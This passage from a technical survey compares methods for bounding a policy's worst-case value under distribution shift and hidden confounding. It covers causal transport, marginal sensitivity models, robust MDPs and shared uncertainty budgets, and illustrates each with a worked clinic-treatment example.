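Zhang and Wang (2026) use "causal" in a different sense in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*. They study decisions based on inputs $X$ and made before the outcome $Y$ is known, such as how much stock to order given the weather when $Y$ is demand. A transport plan moves each logged pair $(\hat X,\hat Y)$ to a new pair $(X,Y)$. They call the plan causal if $X$ is independent of $\hat Y$ given $\hat X$, so the adversary must choose the new weather without looking at the logged demand.

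This restricts what information the plan may use. It involves no causal graph and doesn't require the relationship between weather and demand to stay the same. In the clinic, it would prevent the adversary from turning mild cases into severe ones specifically because those patients were going to recover. The adversary could still lower the recovery rate for either group. The dual form averages over the outcomes recorded for an input before choosing where to move that input, much as ROPE averages rewards within groups.

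The restriction has no effect if every input value occurs only once in the log, as with most continuous inputs, because $\hat X$ then determines $\hat Y$. In an application to investment portfolios, Zhang and Wang therefore grouped similar inputs. They also add an entropy term to the transport cost, which makes the worst-case distribution smooth instead of concentrated on a few points.

Their main experiment evaluated ordering rules on simulated data. They could calculate what any order would have cost from past demand, so they didn't need importance weights. They measured how much of the gap between ordinary training and perfect foresight each method closed. One version of their method closed 60.6% of it with one observation per input value, 45.7% with five and 42.3% with ten. It beat other robust methods in nearly all settings. But the causal restriction has no effect when there is only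 one observation per input value, so the 60.6% must come from something else, such as the smoothing.

### When noise and function can't be separated

The main objection to noise-based sets is that different combinations of noise and function can produce the same data. In the clinic, treated severe patients recover if $U_Y\le0.5$. If they instead recovered when $U_Y>0.5$, while mild patients still recovered when $U_Y\le0.9$, the causal graph and the recovery rates would be the same. Now suppose each patient's $U_Y$ is the higher of two independent draws, as in the earlier example of a noise shift.

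| Severe patients recover if | Their recovery rate before | Their recovery rate after | Value after the shift | Lowest value under any change in $U_Y$'s distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U_Y\le0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.642 | 0 |
| $U_Y>0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.792 | 0.3 |

In the first version, the same noise harms all patients. In the second, noise that harms mild patients helps severe ones, so no change in its distribution can fully harm both groups. No amount of data from the clinic could distinguish the two versions. Canonical models avoid this problem by covering every mix of response types that fits the data.

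Continuous variables can have the same problem. If $U_2$ is normal with mean zero, the two-variable model produces the same data when the sign of $U_2$ is reversed for everyone with a negative $X_1$. Lowering $U_2$ by $\rho$ reduces the average of $X_2$ by $\rho$ in the original model, but doesn't change it in the altered model if $X_1$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. An additive model rules out the altered version, but only by assumption.

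Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, address a related problem in economics, where researchers often assume a convenient noise distribution that the data can't confirm. They evaluate policy changes, such as the effect of a tax on whether firms enter a market. Let $F_*$ be the assumed noise distribution, $k(U,\theta)$ the outcome of interest and $\theta$ the model's unknown parameters. They consider every noise distribution within a KL radius $\delta$ of $F_*$ that still reproduces the observed averages $P$ of some functions $g(U,\theta)$. For given parameters, the lower bound is

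$$\sup_{a>0,\;\lambda}\left\{-a\log E_{F_*}\!\left[e^{-(k(U,\theta)+\lambda^\top g(U,\theta))/a}\right]-a\delta-\lambda^\top P\right\}.$$

This is the KL dual with an extra multiplier for each average that the model must match. They then search for the parameters that give the lowest bound. Their numerical examples are a market-entry game and a model of repeated choices. In the second, the range of possible outcomes is lopsided, and an approximation based on small changes in the noise can miss this asymmetry. Their ball describes uncertainty about the noise in the current population, so an analyst who also expects a shift would have to allow for both.

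The ambiguity doesn't affect a policy's value if the noise keeps its logged distribution, since the value then depends only on the mix of patients and their recovery rates. It is also harmless if only variables without causes shift, because the analyst can treat the recorded variable as the noise. Even in the clinic, a small enough transport ball on $U_Y$ gives the same bound for both versions, because the adversary only moves patients just across a recovery threshold. The ambiguity matters for larger shifts in noise that affects several groups or actions at once. The analyst then has to justify how that noise affects each of them, or compute the bound for every version that fits the log and use the lowest.

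## Allowing for hidden confounding in the logged data

Most of the bounds so far assume that the logged recovery rates are correct for the source population and account only for how the target might differ. This is unsafe if the log is already misleading about what treatment does. In the earlier example, the clinic's doctors preferred to treat robust patients but didn't record frailty. Suppose also that treated patients recover only if they are robust.

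| | Frail patients | Doctors treat, if frail | Doctors treat, if robust | Recovery in the log | Recovery if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 15% | 33% | 53% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe | 55% | 73% | 89% | 50% | 45% |

This model reproduces the clinic's records exactly, but under it the value of treating everyone is 0.73 instead of 0.78. If the managers expect up to 60% severe cases, the method for limiting the input mix gives a lower bound of 0.66, but the true value could be 0.61 even if the managers are right about the shift. Collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

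### Bounds with no assumption about the doctors

The most cautious response is to assume nothing about how the doctors chose. Treatment could then have worked for all or none of the untreated patients, as in the limits that Park and Lee's PATR algorithm falls back on. If the reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the limits for each severity group are

$$e(z)\,m(z,1)+(1-e(z))\,r_{\min}\;\le\;E[Y\mid z,do(1)]\;\le\;e(z)\,m(z,1)+(1-e(z))\,r_{\max}.$$

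*Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024) uses this bound for each state and action. In the clinic, half of the mild cases were treated and 90% of those recovered, so the recovery rate under treatment is between 0.45 and 0.95. For severe cases it is between 0.40 and 0.60. The value of treating everyone is therefore between $0.7\times0.45+0.3\times0.40=0.435$ and $0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.60=0.845$, even with no shift. The interval's width, 0.41, is the share of patients the doctors didn't treat.

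Bounds this wide can't justify a change of policy. The lower bound for treating everyone counts only the patients who were treated and recovered, so it can't exceed the recovery rate the doctors already achieve.

### The marginal sensitivity model

Doctors who rely mostly on recorded information can't have been influenced that strongly by anything else. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, puts a number on this. Let $e(z,u)$ be the probability of treatment for someone with severity $z$ and hidden characteristics $u$. As Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, define it, the model requires

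$$\frac1\Lambda\le\frac{e(z)/(1-e(z))}{e(z,u)/(1-e(z,u))}\le\Lambda .$$

So knowing $u$ changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor $\Lambda$. At $\Lambda=1$ there is no hidden confounding.

The correct importance weight for a treated patient is $1/e(z,u)$, which equals 1 plus the odds of not being treated. These odds are $1/e(z)-1$ on average for the severity group, and $u$ can multiply or divide them by at most $\Lambda$. The weight must therefore lie between

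$$1+\frac1\Lambda\left(\frac1{e(z)}-1\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\Lambda\left(\frac1{e(z)}-1\right).$$

With $\Lambda=2$, the weights are between 1.5 and 3 for mild cases and between 1.125 and 1.5 for severe ones.

The weights also have to average correctly within each severity group. Correct weights make the treated patients represent the whole group, so their average among the treated must be $1/e(z)$, which is 2 for mild cases and 1.25 for severe ones. To find the lowest value, the analyst gives as much weight as possible to patients who didn't recover:

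- Among treated mild cases, the 10% who didn't recover get the maximum weight of 3, which contributes 0.3 to the average. The patients who recovered must contribute the other 1.7. Half of the group was treated, so recovery is $0.5\times1.7=0.85$.
- Among treated severe cases, the patients who recovered already reach their minimum weight of 1.125. They are half of the treated, and 80% of the group was treated, so recovery is $0.8\times0.5\times1.125=0.45$.

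The value is at least $0.7\times0.85+0.3\times0.45=0.73$. The frailty example attains this bound, so it is sharp. Without the averaging requirement, every recovered patient could get the minimum weight, and the bound would drop to 0.608.

| $\Lambda$ | Mild | Severe | Lowest value, current mix | Lowest value, up to 60% severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.467 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
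| 2 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.433 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.42 |

The last column combines confounding in the log with a later change in the patient mix. Combining them is valid only if treatment would produce the same recovery rate within each severity group in both populations. This holds if frailty is equally common within each group in both populations and has the same effect on recovery. The new hospital's doctors can choose treatments differently, since the policy replaces their choices.

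The requirement about frailty is easy to overlook, but the bound can fail without it. Suppose 30% of mild cases at the new hospital are frail, instead of 15%. The recovery rate for mild cases under treatment would then be 0.70, and with 60% severe cases the value would be 0.55, below the bound of 0.61. The combination is therefore hard to defend if the new hospital has more severe cases because its patients are frailer.

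### Confounding over several decisions

A hidden variable can distort an evaluation more when it influences a series of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the actions have no effect. A hidden variable $U$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final reward equals $U$. The decision-maker chooses action 1 with odds of $\sqrt\Gamma$ to 1 if $U=1$, and 1 to $\sqrt\Gamma$ if $U=0$.

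An analyst who evaluates the policy "always choose action 1" in effect averages the rewards of people who received that action every time. After $T$ decisions, the odds that such a person has $U=1$ are $\Gamma^{T/2}$. The true value of the policy is 0.5 for any $T$, but with $\Gamma=2$ the estimated value is 0.59 after one decision, 0.85 after five and 0.97 after ten.

The bias grows because the same $U$ affects every decision. If $U$ were redrawn before each decision and the reward were the average of the draws, the estimate would stay at 0.59 however many decisions there were.

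Namkoong and colleagues conclude that confounding in every decision is too difficult to bound usefully, and they derive a bound for confounding in a single known decision. Their motivating example is sepsis treatment. The doctor who decides whether to give antibiotics on arrival may react to unrecorded conditions, but the care team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

Their $\Gamma$ limits how much the odds of an action can differ between any two values of the hidden variable, whereas $\Lambda$ limits how much the odds at any one value can differ from the average. Setting $\Gamma$ to a given number is therefore stricter than setting $\Lambda$ to the same number. In the frailty example, $\Lambda$ is 2, but $\Gamma$ would have to be 3 to allow for the severe cases.

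In the clinic, $\Gamma=2$ means that if the untreated patients had been treated, their ratio of failures to recoveries could have been twice that of the treated patients. For mild cases, the ratio would rise from 1:9 to 2:9, so 82% of the untreated would have recovered. Averaging this with the 90% recovery rate of the treated half gives 0.86. The same calculation gives 0.47 for severe cases, so the overall value is at least 0.74.

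With more decisions, the analyst uses importance weights for the unconfounded ones and fits a regression that penalises overestimates $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underestimates. The bound is still valid, but it is loose unless the confounded decision is the last one.

They tested the method on a sepsis simulator with five decisions, where unrecorded conditions affected only the first. The true $\Gamma$ was 5. For any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, their bounds showed that giving antibiotics immediately was better than waiting. A simpler bound, which divides positive rewards by $\Gamma$ and multiplies negative ones by it, showed this only for $\Gamma$ up to 1.75.

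In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, the worse of two policies scored higher under standard evaluation at $\Gamma=2$. The lower bound correctly showed that confounding could explain the whole apparent advantage. A conclusion that fails this test, which allows confounding in only one decision, would also fail if several decisions were confounded, but passing the test doesn't guarantee that the conclusion would hold in that case.

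### Hidden variables that change at every step

*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2021) allows confounding in every decision but assumes that the hidden variable is redrawn independently each time. This may be reasonable for the oil shocks that a central bank reacts to, but not for a patient's poverty or undiagnosed chronic illness, which will still be there at the next visit.

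With independent draws, the recorded states still form a Markov decision process, so the analyst can again work one step at a time. For each state and action, the analyst solves a linear program for the weights on the possible next states. Each weight must lie between $e+(1-e)/\Lambda$ and $e+\Lambda(1-e)$, where $e$ is the logged probability of the action, and the weights must average 1. If the next states are recovery and failure, this program gives 0.85 and 0.45 for the clinic, as before. The analyst then repeats the calculation backwards through time.

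Confounding matters only if the hidden variable also affects what happens next. Bruns-Smith therefore adds an optional limit $\Delta$ on how much the hidden variable can change the odds of each next state. In the four test environments, the new policy was better than the behaviour policy if there was no confounding. Without $\Delta$, the lower bound on the new policy's value fell to the behaviour policy's value at $\Lambda=6$ in one environment and at $\Lambda$ below 3 in the other three. With $\Delta=2$, the bound in a gridworld stayed above the behaviour policy's value for every $\Lambda$ tested, up to 10.

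Bruns-Smith also compared the two approaches when only the first decision was confounded:

| Environment | Value without confounding | Bound from Namkoong and colleagues | Bound from Bruns-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.519 | 0.044 | 0.254 |
| Graph | 0.701 | 0.028 | 0.399 |
| Mountain car | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |
| Gridworld | −0.359 | −2.391 | −0.411 |

Bruns-Smith attributes the gap to persistence, because a persistent variable that influenced the first decision can keep affecting every later state. That is probably part of the explanation, but the methods also use different sensitivity models, and the bound from Namkoong and colleagues is loose when the first decision is the confounded one. Giving both methods the same numerical limit improved that bound in the first two environments but left it unusable in the other two. The example with $\Gamma^{T/2}$ is cleaner evidence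 that persistence matters.

Zhang and Bareinboim also assume independent draws but put no limit on the confounding. At each step, if the logged action matches the target policy's, their lower bound uses the logged reward and next state. Otherwise, it uses the lowest possible reward and a move to the worst of all states. In their test, wind pushes an agent around a grid. The behaviour policy takes the wind as an input, but the log doesn't record it. Standard methods gave wrong values for a policy that ignores the wind, while the bounds contained the true values. Such bounds loosen quickly as the number of steps grows. If the clinic made five independent decisions for each patient, treating as often as in the log, only 7% of patients would be treated every time.

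### One cap for confounding and future shift

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) limits the transition probabilities directly. Each next state must be between $1/C$ and $C$ times as likely as in the log. The limit applies whatever causes the difference, so it can cover a confounded log, a changed environment or both.

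In the worst case, every next state keeps $1/C$ of its logged probability, and the rest goes to the worst states until they reach the cap. If $v(s')$ is the worst-case value from state $s'$ onwards, then

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\left[\frac1C\,E[v(s')]+\left(1-\frac1C\right)\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(C+1)}[v(s')]\right],$$

where both terms inside the brackets use the logged transitions from $s$ after action $a$, and CVaR is the average over the worst $1/(C+1)$ of next states.

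The cap may differ by state and action. In the clinic, confounding with $\Lambda=2$ can make an outcome at most 1.5 times as likely as in the log for treated mild cases and 1.2 times for severe ones. With these caps, the value is at least 0.72, slightly below the sharp bound of 0.73. If the analyst also expects future changes in recovery, the factors multiply, so a cap of 1.5 for confounding and 1.2 for a later change requires a combined cap of 1.8.

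Bennett and colleagues estimate the bound from three fitted functions: the worst-case value, the threshold that separates the worst next states from the rest, and how often the policy would visit each state in the worst case. Small errors in these functions have a second-order effect on the estimated bound, and no regular estimator has a lower variance in large samples. The analyst can also compute a standard error and subtract 1.64 times it from the estimated bound to allow for sampling error.

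The combined estimator was tested on a simulated control problem, in ten runs of 20,000 transitions each. When $C=1$, its mean squared error was 0.000005, compared with 0.00024 for the value function alone. For caps of 2, 4 and 8, the error was only 9% to 20% lower, a small reduction given how much the results varied between runs.

This method also requires hidden variables to be redrawn at each step. The sharpness result therefore doesn't extend to patients with an unrecorded chronic illness, and their true outcomes could be worse than the bound.

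### Choosing a policy under confounding

For a single decision, Hess and colleagues use the marginal sensitivity model to learn policies with any number of treatments. An earlier robust method had to search for the worst-case weights and the best policy at the same time. Hess and colleagues calculate the worst case with a formula, so they only need to search for the policy. Their estimate of the bound also has the lowest possible variance in large samples.

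In simulations, they varied the true strength of the confounding and gave both robust methods the correct $\Lambda$. The table shows the improvement over choosing treatments at random:

| True $\Lambda$ | Importance weighting | Doubly robust | Earlier robust method | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
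| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Being cautious about hidden confounding hurts performance slightly when confounding is weak and helps a lot when it is strong. When the true $\Lambda$ was 7, the new method outperformed the ordinary doubly robust method even if the analyst assumed $\Lambda$ was 100.

The test on real data is harder to interpret. It used the International Stroke Trial, with four treatments and time to death as the outcome. Hess and colleagues created confounding by deleting 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removing blood pressure from the data. Their method, at $\Lambda=24$, found the best policy of all those tested.

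But if the four treatments were equally common, these deletions can't change the odds of any treatment by more than a factor of about 3.1. An analyst who knew exactly how the data had been confounded would have had no reason to choose 24. The high setting may have helped for another reason, such as by favouring treatments with less variable outcomes.

### When outcomes differ in the target population

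A randomised trial has no hidden confounding, but its results may not carry over to a target population. For example, a gene that changes how people respond to a drug may be more common in that population than among the trial's participants. In *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026) allow for this by assuming that, among people with the same recorded traits and treatment, the distribution of outcomes changes by at most a factor $C$ between the trial and the target. Bennett and colleagues limit changes in transitions in the same way. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues also assume that the target population's recorded traits are known.

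The worst case also has the same form. In the clinic with $C=2$, each outcome keeps half of its logged probability, so severe cases start with 25% recoveries and 25% failures. The remaining 50% can all go to failures, so the worst-case recovery rate is 0.25. Mild cases start with 45% recoveries and 5% failures, but failures can rise only to 20%, so the worst-case rate is 0.80. With the current mix of cases, the value is at least 0.635. If the log may also be confounded with $\Lambda=2$, the analyst starts from recovery rates of 0.85 for mild cases and 0.45 for severe cases, which lowers the worst-case rates to 0.70 and 0.225.

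The published algorithm computes a looser bound than this one. The theory requires probabilities to add up to 1 for each kind of patient, but the algorithm requires this only for each treatment group as a whole. In the clinic example, it would pool all treated patients, let failures double from 22% to 44%, and report 0.56 instead of 0.635. That bound is still valid, but it isn't sharp because the algorithm also lets the patient mix change, even though the analyst already knows the mix.

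The main simulation used 500 trial participants and 1,000 people from the target population. At $C=1.4$, the interval for the treatment effect contained the true effect in 98% of runs. At $C=2$, it contained the true effect in every run and had an average width of 2.76, compared with 14.6 for an interval based only on the range of possible outcomes. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true effect in about 70% of runs. In a related test, the ordinary interval's coverage fell from about half to under 10% as the trial grew from 200 to 5,000 participants, because the interval narrowed around the wrong value.

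Asiaee and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest $C$ at which the interval includes zero. Readers can then judge whether a shift of that size is plausible, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a single cap.

### What would have happened to the same patient

Even with no hidden confounding, the logged data may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question, such as whether a treated mild patient who recovered would also have recovered as a severe case. The answer depends on how the same noise would affect the patient in both situations, which can't be determined from the log.

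Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive bounds over all causal models that fit the data. If the observed outcome had probability $p$ and the outcome in question would have had probability $q$ under the other state or action, then without further assumptions the counterfactual probability lies between

$$\max\left(0,\frac{q-(1-p)}{p}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min\left(1,\frac qp\right).$$

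For the patient in the clinic, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, so the probability is between 0.44 and 0.56. The two versions of the clinic's recovery function, one in which severe patients recover if $U_Y\le0.5$ and one in which they recover if $U_Y>0.5$, give exactly these two values. Lally and colleagues also assume that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case, which raises the lower bound to 0.5.

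Computing such intervals for every transition along an observed path gives an interval counterfactual decision process, which is then solved for the policy with the highest worst-case reward. The formulas for the intervals replace a linear program over canonical models, which would need $10^{20}$ response types for a problem with ten states and two actions.

They compared the method with Gumbel-max, a popular causal model that gives a single answer to each counterfactual question. In a sepsis simulator, the worst-case reward averaged over 100 observed paths was 1,660 for their policies and −85 for the Gumbel-max policies. In an unpredictable gridworld, also averaged over 100 paths, it was −81 for theirs and −230 for Gumbel-max. Their method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward, so it was bound to score higher on this measure, and only the size of the gap is informative. For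 one sepsis path that ended badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. Building the counterfactual process was 4 to 251 times faster with the formulas.

These bounds do not protect against hidden confounding in the log, because Lally and colleagues assume there is none. They also assume that the transition probabilities are known. Under both assumptions, a policy's average value is already known exactly. In their off-policy test, the bounds, averaged over up to 100 paths, contained this value. The method is useful for reviewing individual cases, for example to find the decision that might have saved a particular patient.

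## How much each restriction tightens the bound

Removing distributions from a shift set $\mathcal Q$ can raise a policy's worst-case value but never lower it. Every distribution $Q$ in the remaining set $\mathcal Q'$ is also in $\mathcal Q$, so its value $E_Q[Y(\pi)]$ is at least $\underline V(\pi)$, the worst-case value over $\mathcal Q$. The worst-case value over $\mathcal Q'$ is the infimum of these values, so it is also at least $\underline V(\pi)$.

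A restriction leaves the bound unchanged if it still allows the old worst-case distribution, or others that are equally bad or arbitrarily close to it. Whether the bound tightens therefore depends on whether the restriction rules out all of these, not on how many distributions it rules out in total.

A rectangular set can have a much larger volume than a non-rectangular one without increasing the worst-case loss nearly as much, which weakens a common argument against rectangular sets. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares separate limits on each parameter, which form a cube, with a single limit on the total distance, which forms a ball inside the cube. With ten parameters, the cube has about 400 times the volume of the ball, and most of the extra volume is near the corners, where many parameters shift far at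 once. But if the value is a weighted sum of the parameters, the largest loss over the cube is at most $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times the largest loss over the ball. If only one parameter affects the value, the two losses are equal.

### The clinic under each limit

The table gives the worst-case value of treating everyone in the clinic, assuming no hidden confounding. A factor of 2 means no outcome can become more than twice as likely. For recovery, this limit applies separately to mild and severe cases.

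| What may shift | Limit | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.78 |
| Severity mix | At most 40% severe (an expert's cap) | 0.74 |
| Severity mix | Factor of 2 | 0.66 |
| Recovery | Factor of 2 | 0.56 |
| Anything (joint ball) | Factor of 2 | 0.56 |
| Severity mix | None | 0.50 |
| Severity mix and recovery | Factor of 2 each | 0.32 |
| Anything (joint ball) | Factor of 4 | 0.12 |
| Recovery | None | 0 |

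Fixing the severity mix does not tighten the bound here if recovery may shift by a factor of 2. The joint ball's worst case doubles the failure rate from 22% to 44% of patients, regardless of which recoveries are removed to make room. In one such case, 30% of patients are still severe, none of them recover, and 80% of mild patients do. That population has the logged mix, so it is still allowed when the analyst fixes the mix.

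How much a restriction tightens the bound depends on the numbers. At a factor of 2.5, failures among severe patients have already reached 100%. Fixing the mix then raises the bound from 0.45 to 0.525. A KL ball has only one worst case, which at a radius of 0.1 raises the severe share to 40%. Fixing the mix rules out that worst case but raises the bound only from 0.58 to 0.60.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, report much larger gains from the same restriction. They study shifts in which the rewards change but the inputs don't, and argue that a joint ball wastes its budget on other shifts. In their simulation with 7,500 records, they measured each learned policy's worst-case value when only the rewards shift:

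| KL radius | Their method | Joint-ball method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.227 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.078 | 0.018 |

The shape of the shift set probably doesn't explain most of this gap. Both sets shrink to the logged distribution as the radius goes to zero, so the two methods should learn similar policies there, but the gap is widest at the smallest radius. Differences in estimation are a likelier cause, since the joint-ball method was designed for known behaviour probabilities but had to use estimated ones. The two methods' lowest rewards over 100 randomly shifted datasets at a radius of 0.1 were also much closer, at 0.208 and 0.188.

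### Matching the sets

The bound is lower when each mechanism is limited to a factor of 2 than when the joint distribution is, even though the first restriction uses more causal knowledge, because separate limits multiply. If severe cases become twice as common and failure among them becomes twice as likely, severe failures become four times as common. The smallest joint ball that contains all the shifts allowed by the separate limits has a factor of 4 and a bound of 0.12, so the causal structure raises the bound by 0.20.

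The analyst can instead divide the joint ball's factor of 2 between the mechanisms, giving each a factor of $\sqrt2$. The severe share can then rise to 42%, and failure can rise to 14% for mild cases and 71% for severe ones. The resulting bound is 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the joint ball.

For KL divergence, the limits add instead of multiplying, as in Mu and colleagues' factored sets. At a radius of 0.1, the worst case in the joint ball uses about 0.02 nats on the mix and 0.08 on recovery.

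For the transport limits used by Luong and colleagues, even a joint ball whose radius is the sum of the separate limits can be too small to contain every population they allow. Suppose that moving a patient to the other severity group counts as a distance of 1, and so does changing an outcome. The limits are 0.1 on the severity mix and 0.1 on recovery within each group. In the worst case, 40% of patients are severe, recovery is 0.8 for mild cases and 0.4 for severe ones, and the value is 0.64. This population is 0.24 away from the logged one, because patients who become severe also face the lower recovery rate of severe cases. Any joint ball that contains it gives a bound of at most 0.54.

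Matching by containment guarantees that the causal bound is at least as high as the joint one. This guarantee does not hold if the analyst instead makes each set just large enough to include one particular population. For example, the population in the transport example has a value of 0.64. A joint density-ratio ball needs a factor of 1.71 to include it and gives a bound of 0.62. Separate limits need a factor of 1.33 for the mix and a factor of 2 for recovery, since failure doubles among mild patients. But the factor of 2 also applies to severe patients, so the bound is only 0.48. With a separate recovery factor for each severity group (2 for mild and 1.2 for severe), the bound would be exactly 0.64.

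A comparison between two methods means little if they share only a nominal radius. ROPE's comparison with the joint ball is meaningful because a cap on some of the inputs implies the same cap on whole records.

### Letting only a few mechanisms shift

If the managers believe that either the mix or recovery could change by a factor of 2, but not both, the worst-case value is the lower of 0.66 and 0.56, which is well above the 0.32 when both can change. The calculation is easy because the analyst can solve each case separately and take the lowest value. With 20 mechanisms, of which at most three may shift, there are 1,140 cases.

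Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, develop this idea for sequences of decisions. They let at most $D$ states depart from their logged parameters, and show how to choose $D$ if the departures are independent. For 20 parts that each have a 5% chance of shifting, their formula gives a limit of four shifts at 95% confidence, while an exact calculation gives three. The assumption of independence is the argument's weak point. An epidemic could bring in more severe cases and exhaust the staff at the same time, and the managers would then be wrong to rule out the combination.

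The bound also depends on when the adversary chooses what to change. Suppose that recovery can get worse by a factor of 2 in only one severity group. If the adversary must choose the group in advance, the worst choice is the severe group, and the value is 0.63. If it can wait to see which kind of patient arrives, it can worsen recovery in either group, and the value is 0.56. A fixed choice is more realistic for a lasting difference between two hospitals, but Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is then NP-hard in general. The problem is tractable if only the rewards can change.

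The analyst can solve the version where the adversary waits by working backwards through time. For each state and number of remaining shifts, the analyst takes the lower of the value with this step's logged parameters and the value with its worst parameters, which uses up one shift. For example, suppose a course of five treatments works only if all five succeed, and each succeeds with probability 0.9, or 0.8 after a shift. The course works with probability 0.59 if nothing shifts. In the worst case, this falls to 0.33 if every step can shift, but only to 0.52 if just one can.

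If no state can occur twice, the counter method also gives a valid bound for the harder problem. An adversary who waits can do everything that one who chooses in advance can do, so the bound for the waiting adversary can't be higher.

### Sharing one budget

Another option is to let every mechanism shift under a shared budget. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) limits the product of the density ratios along every possible path. In the clinic, a path is a severity and an outcome. With a budget of 2, the adversary could keep the severity mix fixed and double the failure rate in each group. Alternatively, it could double the severe share to 60%, which uses up the budget for severe patients and leaves their recovery rate at 0.5. Mild patients are then 4/7 as common as before, so their failure rate can rise by a factor of 3.5, to 35%. Both shifts give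 a value of 0.56.

This equals the joint ball's bound, and Chow and colleagues state that the equality holds in general. Sharing the budget across all the mechanisms therefore removes both the pessimism of separate limits and the benefit of the causal factorisation. The equality requires that the change at each step can depend on the full history. The result as printed allows it to depend only on the previous state, and the joint ball can then be strictly larger. For example, with three fair coin tosses, a budget of 2 and a cost equal to the number of heads, the third toss in the joint ball's worst case depends on the first as well as the second.

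A shared budget makes the calculation harder because the groups can no longer be treated separately. If each group's recovery rate can fall by up to 0.3, the worst case is a fall of 0.3 in both groups, whatever the mix of patients, and the value at the current mix is 0.48. If the two falls can add up to at most 0.3, the worst case at the current mix is a fall of 0.3 among mild patients, who are more common, and the value is 0.57. If 60% of patients were severe, the whole fall would be among them instead. The analyst can't find the worst recovery rate for one group without knowing how common the other group is and how much of the budget it uses.

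In a sequential problem, this breaks the robust Bellman equation, which needs a rectangular set. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a milder form of rectangularity is enough, where actions can share a limit only if they are in the same state. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) quotes a theorem that, without any rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard when the set is a general polyhedron.

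Some shared budgets can still be handled step by step. Chow and colleagues do this by adding the remaining budget to the state. Because the remaining budget is continuous, they solve the problem at a grid of values and interpolate between them, with bounded error.

Kumar and colleagues put one limit $\beta$ on the combined size of all changes in the transition probabilities. This set is the union of infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing $\beta$ among states and actions. The worst-case value is

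$$V-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{(k^\top v)(d^\top b)}{1+\gamma\,k^\top v_b}.$$

Here $V$ is the policy's logged value, $v$ contains the logged value of each state, and $d$ measures how often the policy visits each state. The adversary chooses $b$, the share of the budget used in each state (averaged over the policy's actions), and $k$, the direction in which probability moves between next states. The term $v_b$ is the discounted total of $b$ from each state onwards. So the adversary mainly uses its budget in frequently visited states and moves probability from good next states to bad ones.

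The formula requires a budget small enough that no probability becomes negative, which is impossible if some transitions never occur in the log. Kumar and colleagues also show that the general hardness proof doesn't cover these sets, because the proof needs many linear constraints and the sets have only one limit. The problem could still be hard, but *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reports a polynomial-time method for budgets that limit the sum of the absolute changes.

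### Known directions of change

Knowing the direction of a change helps only if it rules out the harmful direction. The clinic's bound is 0.32 when the mix and recovery can each shift by a factor of 2. If the managers learn that the severe share can only rise, the bound stays at 0.32 because the worst case is still possible. If they learn that the share can only fall, the bound rises to 0.56. If they learn instead that recovery can only improve, it rises to 0.66.

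These constraints are easy to add because each concerns one mechanism. In Avery and colleagues' structural equations, for example, an analyst could start a coefficient's interval at its logged value instead of extending it in both directions. This keeps the set rectangular and the program the same size.

A constraint that links several parts of the model can rule out more shifts than separate limits on each part. Suppose a new cause of failure would lower recovery by the same number of percentage points for mild and severe patients. The factor of 2 allows a fall of at most 10 points for mild patients, so the same limit applies to severe patients. With up to 60% severe cases, the bound rises from 0.32 to 0.56. The analyst can no longer treat the groups separately, but in this example the size of the shared fall is the only unknown fall to search over.

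### Data from other populations

Data from a second hospital can tighten the bound if its recovery mechanism is the same as the target's. If its recovery rates are 0.85 for mild cases and 0.45 for severe cases, the analyst replaces the factor-of-2 limit on recovery with these rates. If up to 60% of cases can be severe, the bound is 0.61.

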